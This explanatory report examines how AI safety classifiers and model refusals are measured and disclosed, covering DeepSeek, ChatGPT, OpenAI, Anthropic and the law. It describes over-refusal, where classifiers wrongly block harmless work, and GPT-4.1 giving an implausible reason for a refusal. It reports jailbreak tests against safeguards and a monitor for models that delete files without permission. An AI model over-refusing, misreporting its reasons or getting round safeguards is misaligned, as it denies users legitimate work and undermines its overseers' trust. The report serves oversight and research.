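| Refusals change but the model's name doesn't | A new classifier or threshold | New weights under the same name, a changed system prompt or tool, or chance |

Repeating a request helps rule out chance, and using the same system prompt on both services rules out a difference in system prompts. Routing is harder to rule out because an app may not reveal which model answered. A hidden safeguard like the one Fable 5 briefly had may leave none of these signs.

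### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, so outsiders could run it without the company's app. WIRED's *Here’s How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) compared R1 in DeepSeek's app, on a hosting platform called Together AI, and on one of WIRED's own computers. TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* reports that WIRED found censorship in both the app and the model's training.

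Some of the censorship in DeepSeek's app came from filters on the company's servers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), these filters monitored prompts and answers, and interrupted or overwrote responses on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But some censorship remained outside the app. TechCrunch tried a copy of the model hosted by another company, Groq. The model answered a question about the Kent State shootings in the United States, but replied "I cannot answer" when asked about Tiananmen.

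In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but that three models from OpenAI and Meta did not treat as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock positive statement about China (97.3% of cases) or an explicit refusal (2.7%). The behaviour persists in copies that people run privately, although an app user who saw such a reply might reasonably suspect a filter.

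R1 can also leave things out without refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 99 frequently censored topics and found that R1's reasoning nearly always contained more of the prompt's keywords than its final answer did. Length probably explains some of that difference, since the reasoning is often longer than the answer.

Comparing an online chat model with a downloaded one can mislead if the two models differ. Fortune (2025) ran a small version of DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop and found that it would discuss Tiananmen and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 had refused to do. But the full R1 was too large for a laptop, and the small version was a Qwen or Llama model to which DeepSeek had transferred some of R1's knowledge. The different weights could explain the different answers, so the comparison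 doesn't establish that a filter caused the online refusals.

DeepSeek's API doesn't give unfiltered access to the model either. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found that the API often rejected correctly formatted requests with error 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk". So if the app and the API both refuse a request, the refusals may come from filters rather than the model's weights.

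Even a refusal that comes from the weights may not be specific to DeepSeek. Naseh and colleagues checked an earlier set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many were harmful requests that merely had a Chinese setting.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, removed the text it had already shown, and displayed the error "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison lists three more names in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* and notes that the API was unaffected.

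Together, the two signs strongly suggest a filter in the app. A system prompt could have made the model avoid the names, but it wouldn't have made the app delete text already on the screen. A connection fault wouldn't have kept occurring with the same few names. OpenAI then confirmed that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name. It fixed the problem for that name within about a week, but the other names still stopped the chatbot.

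Several of the people whose names caused errors had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, but this doesn't fully explain which names were blocked. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet his name caused no error in a test. The filter may not have been a classifier, since a simple list of forbidden names would have behaved the same way.

### When refusals change under the same model name

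Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the following days, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had not announced either change.

The new abortion refusals came with reasons, such as "potentially dangerous procedural details", which suggests that the model wrote them. The increase could still have several causes, including updated weights, a hidden instruction and chance. The rise to 20% came from two pages, so the category must have had about ten. If a model had a constant 10% chance of refusing each of ten pages, it would refuse two or more in about a quarter of rounds.

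The researchers therefore reran some pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in earlier rounds. At that rate, a single check would miss the refusal a quarter of the time. The reruns show that most of these refusals were repeatable, but they can't show exactly how much the rate rose because the pages weren't run 100 times before the change.

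Dai and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been related to the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication, though they call this speculation. They tracked 52 categories, so some changes would coincide with the news by chance.

A sudden change in refusals can be hard to diagnose. *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"* (He, 2026), a Microsoft employee's complaint about Azure, reports that the model started refusing even the message "hi", although nobody had changed the code or the system prompt. Turning off the web search tool stopped the refusals, but a Microsoft moderator blamed the content filter's settings. The refusals were plain sentences, without the code that Azure's filter is supposed to return.

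In Mujtaba's thread about a nearly identical refusal, different people blamed a safety layer that customers can't configure, an overloaded server and a stricter model. Neither thread includes the full API response, which might have ruled out some of these explanations.

### Counting every refusal as the model's choice

AI Watchman counts any error or explicit refusal as a refusal, whatever caused it. This is a sensible way to measure what users can't get, but the totals don't reliably show how cautious each model is. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less.

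However, GPT-4.1 attributed 69.8% of its refusals to the length of the text, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Leaving those out gives:

GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of the difference disappears. The calculation is rough because the percentages may cover slightly different periods, and the stated reason for a refusal isn't always believable. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page about the persecution of the Uyghurs on the grounds that it was too long, but it repeated longer pages in over 380 cases.

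Similar refusal rates can also have different causes. DeepSeek's API refused 2.5% of the English pages and 2.7% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese refusals generally came as error codes, while some of the English ones were written replies. The filter and the model may therefore have accounted for different shares of the refusals in each language.

Fallback creates a further problem. Suppose a researcher sends Fable 5 1,000 harmless biology questions. A classifier blocks 100, and Fable 5 itself declines nine of the other 900. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 receives the 100 blocked questions and declines six.

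| What the researcher counts | Refusals | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusals, with fallback on | 9 + 6 = 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Blocks and written refusals, with fallback off | 100 + 9 = 109 of 1,000 | 10.9% |
| Fable 5's own refusals of questions the classifier let through | 9 of 900 | 1.0% |

A study could report any of these as "Fable 5's refusal rate". Even the last one doesn't show how the model would behave without the classifier, because the classifier removed the questions that looked most dangerous. Fable 5 might have answered all 100 of them or refused all 100, so its own refusal rate on the full set could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. Narrowing that range would require testing a version with the classifiers switched off, like the ones OpenAI gave SecureBio for its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

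## What do developers disclose about their classifiers?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic all say they use or supply safety classifiers and name the main subjects these cover. They publish much less about how often the classifiers are wrong. They usually publish definitions for filters that cover common kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, but disclose less about the classifiers that guard against weapons and hacking.

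### What each developer publishes

In the table, "withheld" means the company says it is keeping something back. A dash means only that the company's main documents on the classifier don't seem to include the item, so it may appear elsewhere.

| | OpenAI's endpoint | OpenAI's weapons and hacking monitor | Azure | Gemini API | Llama Guard 4 | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
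| Categories | all 13 listed | subjects named, with examples | listed | adjustable ones listed | all 14 listed | main areas named, "general harms" not broken down |
| Policy text | short definitions | summary, fuller report withheld | definitions and examples for each severity | one-line definitions | category descriptions | sample rules from an early version |
| Thresholds | — | — | deployer picks a severity | deployer picks a probability level | deployer's choice | — |
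| Errors on test sets | AUPRC, public data | recall, private data | — | — | recall and false-positive rate, private data | several rates, mostly private data |
| Figures from real traffic | — | — | — | — | depends on the deployer | share of queries or sessions flagged |
| Notice of a block | scores and flags | warning or error | error or finish reason | error code | verdict and category | stop reason or fallback notice |
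| Data kept for safety | — | — | — | — | deployer's choice | 30 days at launch, later changed for enterprises |
| Outside testing | open to any user | SecureBio and four private firms | open to customers | open to customers | open to anyone | bounties and government testers |

Two other developers have published some details. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 describes filters that check inputs for requests about biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek explained its filter in the September 2025 *Nature* version of its R1 paper. The filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model checks the conversation against written safety standards to determine whether it should be retracted. The paper includes the instructions for this review, which is more than most Western developers have disclosed, but outsiders can't confirm that DeepSeek's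 app still uses them.

### What an outsider can check

A detailed policy lets deployers predict some of what a classifier will block. Microsoft, for example, rates pictures promoting a "No Hate Speech" movement as low-severity hate content, because that level includes positive messages about protecting a group. An anti-racism charity that chose Azure's strictest threshold could expect the filter to block its posters. Only testing, however, can show whether a classifier follows its published definitions.

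Classifiers are easiest to test when developers release the weights. Anyone can run Meta's Llama Guard on their own labelled messages, try every threshold, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. They don't need Meta's permission, and Meta can't see the messages.

OpenAI keeps the weights of its moderation endpoint private, but outsiders can check the endpoint almost as easily as an open-weight classifier. They can send it the texts from the public test set and recalculate the AUPRC wherever the labels are public. OpenAI warns that its tests don't cover more recent datasets.

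A public test set can also hide differences between classifiers. On OpenAI's private test with several policies at once, its internal Safety Reasoner scored about six points higher than the larger of its two downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models. On the public 2022 set, OpenAI reports an F1 of 82.8% for Safety Reasoner and 82.9% for both gpt-oss-safeguard models, so someone who saw only that result would conclude that the downloadable classifiers were as good as the internal one.

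Outsiders can't check a published rate without its test set. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon jailbreak. That figure depends on which variations of the technique Anthropic tried. A hundred near-copies of one prompt would be a much easier test than a hundred independent attempts to adapt it.

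Even the definition of a figure can be uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% as a share of all production traffic, but Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05% on either reading. The figure doesn't determine precision, which was zero if all the flagged queries were harmless but could be anything if the figure counts every flag.

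Anthropic also compares its models' safeguards without giving rates. According to its system card for Fable 5.1, the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A deployer concerned about blocks can use this to choose a model, but not to estimate how many blocks to expect.

### Measuring a closed classifier from outside

Outsiders can estimate some error rates. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that sent harmless exam questions from MMLU to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control. If Fable 5 blocks a question that Opus 4.8 answers, Fable 5's stricter classifiers are the likely cause. But the classifiers run on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same, so the results apply only to the day of the test.

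Low error rates also take a lot of requests to confirm. If a classifier blocks a share p of harmless requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no blocks in n attempts is:

P(no blocks) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, the chance of seeing no blocks in 6,000 such requests is about 5%. An outsider would have to send about 6,000 harmless requests without a single block to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%. The requests would also have to resemble ordinary use, and only the developer has a representative sample of that. Exam questions can show that a classifier wrongly blocks harmless virology questions, but not how often a typical user will be blocked.

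A classifier's misses are harder to measure than its false positives because the tester has to send harmful requests. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that its monitors repeatedly flag, so an unauthorized tester could lose access before finishing. Independent estimates of recall therefore come mostly from tests of tools such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, or from testers who have the developer's permission.

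### Does ChatGPT use the public moderation endpoint?

OpenAI discloses in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it checks prompts, answers and uploads in ChatGPT with automated tools "such as an internal version of our /moderations API". If it finds a problem, it typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding.

ChatGPT's filter is therefore related to the public endpoint but isn't the same service. OpenAI doesn't explain there how the internal version differs, and the words "such as" mean it may also use other tools. Around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that "several" of its moderation classifiers were available through the endpoint, which suggests that others weren't. The monitor for biology, chemistry and hacking is another separate system.

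This may explain the Portuguese message about a time clock, which the endpoint flagged for violence and ChatGPT accepted. The internal version might have given the message a lower score or used a higher cut-off, or OpenAI might have decided that the flag didn't justify a block. Deployers can't tell which of these happened, so they can't rely on the endpoint to predict what ChatGPT will refuse. Similarly, bias in the endpoint gives researchers a reason to look for the same bias in ChatGPT, but doesn't show that ChatGPT has it.

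### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers could use the details. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI says includes information that could help attackers. OpenAI also withholds the three biological attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, though it has shared them with selected outsiders.

Many of OpenAI's internal testers could read the safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, and the company says that this made jailbreaks easier to find. Because the testers had both, the result doesn't show how much the policies alone would help an attacker.

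Developers have more reason to withhold some details than others. A list of the exact steps that a classifier looks for could help an attacker word a request to avoid them. A false-positive rate is much less useful, because knowing that a system blocks one harmless question in 2,000 doesn't reveal which harmful ones get through. A miss rate is more sensitive, since a 5% rate implies that one attempt in 20 succeeds on average, but a persistent attacker will soon discover that anyway.

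Keeping the rules secret also works less well once many people use the product. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) predicts that almost every corporate security team's first shared document about Fable 5 will be a list of prompts that get past its fallbacks. A classifier that blocks too much legitimate security work gives defenders a reason to find and record the same gaps that attackers look for.

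Anthropic has also argued that a hidden filter can be narrower and so make fewer mistakes. That argument looks weaker now that the company has reported few false positives from the visible safeguard that replaced Fable 5's hidden one.

### What users can contest

To contest a block, a user has to know about it and have a way to appeal. OpenAI has a form for appealing enforcement actions such as account closures, but it may not cover withheld answers. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, last updated in July 2026, gives a non-exhaustive list of these actions that includes closing an account, issuing a warning and stopping someone from sharing content, but not withholding an answer. People who build custom GPTs (chatbots made within ChatGPT) can appeal through the product if OpenAI's checks stop them from distributing one.

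Forrester complains that Anthropic decides what Fable 5's safeguards cover and how sensitive they are "without any real public governance structure". A business can measure how much of its own traffic is blocked and complain, but it can't change the threshold. Anthropic had recently expanded its verification programmes when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but it still decides who is admitted to them.

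A developer can't hear an appeal for every blocked question about toxins, and explaining exactly what triggered a block would help attackers reword the request. But it could publish how many complaints about blocks it receives in each category, and how many it accepts, without revealing any rules.

### Blaming the model for the classifier

Poor disclosure also leads people to misjudge the model. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, users insisted that it had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking firm needed a day to show that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said it would notify users of every fallback, but users can't tell from a notice about one request that a new classifier has made fallbacks more common.

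Benchmarks have the same problem. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th). Answers from Opus 4.8 are unlikely to explain the drop, since even Opus 4, a much older model, scored 74.2%. The test probably counted blocked questions as wrong. If so, and if the blocked questions were no harder than the rest, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the questions (1 − 55.56 ÷ 93.18).

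On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the effect was much smaller. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and 17.6% of the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined result was 22.0%, which makes it possible to estimate how many tasks were diverted:

diverted share = (22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 24% with or without the diverted tasks. Fable 5 was one point behind on the tasks it completed itself and two points behind overall, so the fallbacks accounted for about half of the gap.

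*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that testing the model without its classifiers wouldn't fully solve this, because the public can't use that version. Publishing scores both with and without classifiers is more useful. Anthropic did so in one table for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. paddo notes a 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench, which a footnote attributes to the cyber safeguards.

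OpenAI separates the two layers differently, by testing Astra's refusals without the production safeguards. Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since no classifiers were running, the improvement must come from the model. That gain is probably larger than attackers would notice in practice, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models.

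### Error rates and privacy

To measure errors on real traffic, someone has to keep some conversations and decide which blocks were wrong. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required that all traffic on models of Fable 5's class be kept for 30 days, including traffic on other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new models on the data, and said the data would help it reduce false positives and detect attacks spread over many requests. Forrester warned that the rule overrode agreements in which businesses had paid for their data not to be kept.

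Anthropic changed its policy in September. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, automated monitoring now runs on enterprise customers' own clouds, and Anthropic analyses some data where there is "substantial evidence" of misuse. This is better for confidentiality, but a harmless request that a classifier wrongly blocks is unlikely to provide such evidence, so Anthropic may now see fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

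Privacy can also limit what users learn. OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra that checks whether the model is acting against the user's instructions, for example by deleting files without permission. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but because OpenAI has promised not to store some customers' data, it can't always give those customers a detailed explanation.

### What the law requires

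California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how involved outside evaluators were. They can redact details for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but they must justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

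The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore concerns classifiers against biological weapons and major cyberattacks, but not ordinary filters for hate speech or self-harm. It doesn't require developers to disclose a false-positive rate for any of these classifiers or filters.

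The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and lists input and output filtering separately from training a model to refuse. Developers who sign the chapter agree to describe their safeguards and their limits to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but they can leave out details that would weaken their protections. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

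The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, comes closer to requiring companies to disclose error rates. Many of the companies it covers must report annually on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. OpenAI's report for 2024 covers ChatGPT accounts that the company closed over content, as well as moderation in specific features such as ChatGPT Search. But the act defines moderation in terms of content that users provide, so the reporting requirement may not apply to an answer that the model writes and a classifier withholds.

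### What outside testers have found

Developers now publish more results from outside testers, but some are stronger evidence than others. Anthropic reports that an external partner, which it doesn't name, sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 reportedly complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute's own attack got answers to single questions within hours. Developers can prepare for public techniques, so resisting them is weak evidence of how a system will cope with a new one.

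The results also depend on what counts as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI's four private testing firms had to show first that a jailbreak produced help that the policy forbids, and then that the model remained capable while giving it, which OpenAI measured with ExploitBench. A jailbreak that got past every safeguard but left the model bad at hacking might therefore not count. This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but finding "no qualifying jailbreaks" is a weaker result than finding none at all.

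Outside tests can also combine the two layers. SecureBio's BioTIER counts blocks by the system together with "soft" refusals, in which the answer lacks substance. It measured a rise in wrong refusals between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Refusal training, rather than a stricter classifier, may be responsible for part of that rise, because wrong refusals also rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's own biology test of the models without classifiers, though the two tests used different questions.

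When a system can fall back to another model, testers also need to record which model answered. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A tester who recorded only whether each attack worked would have wrongly attributed those successes to Fable 5.1.
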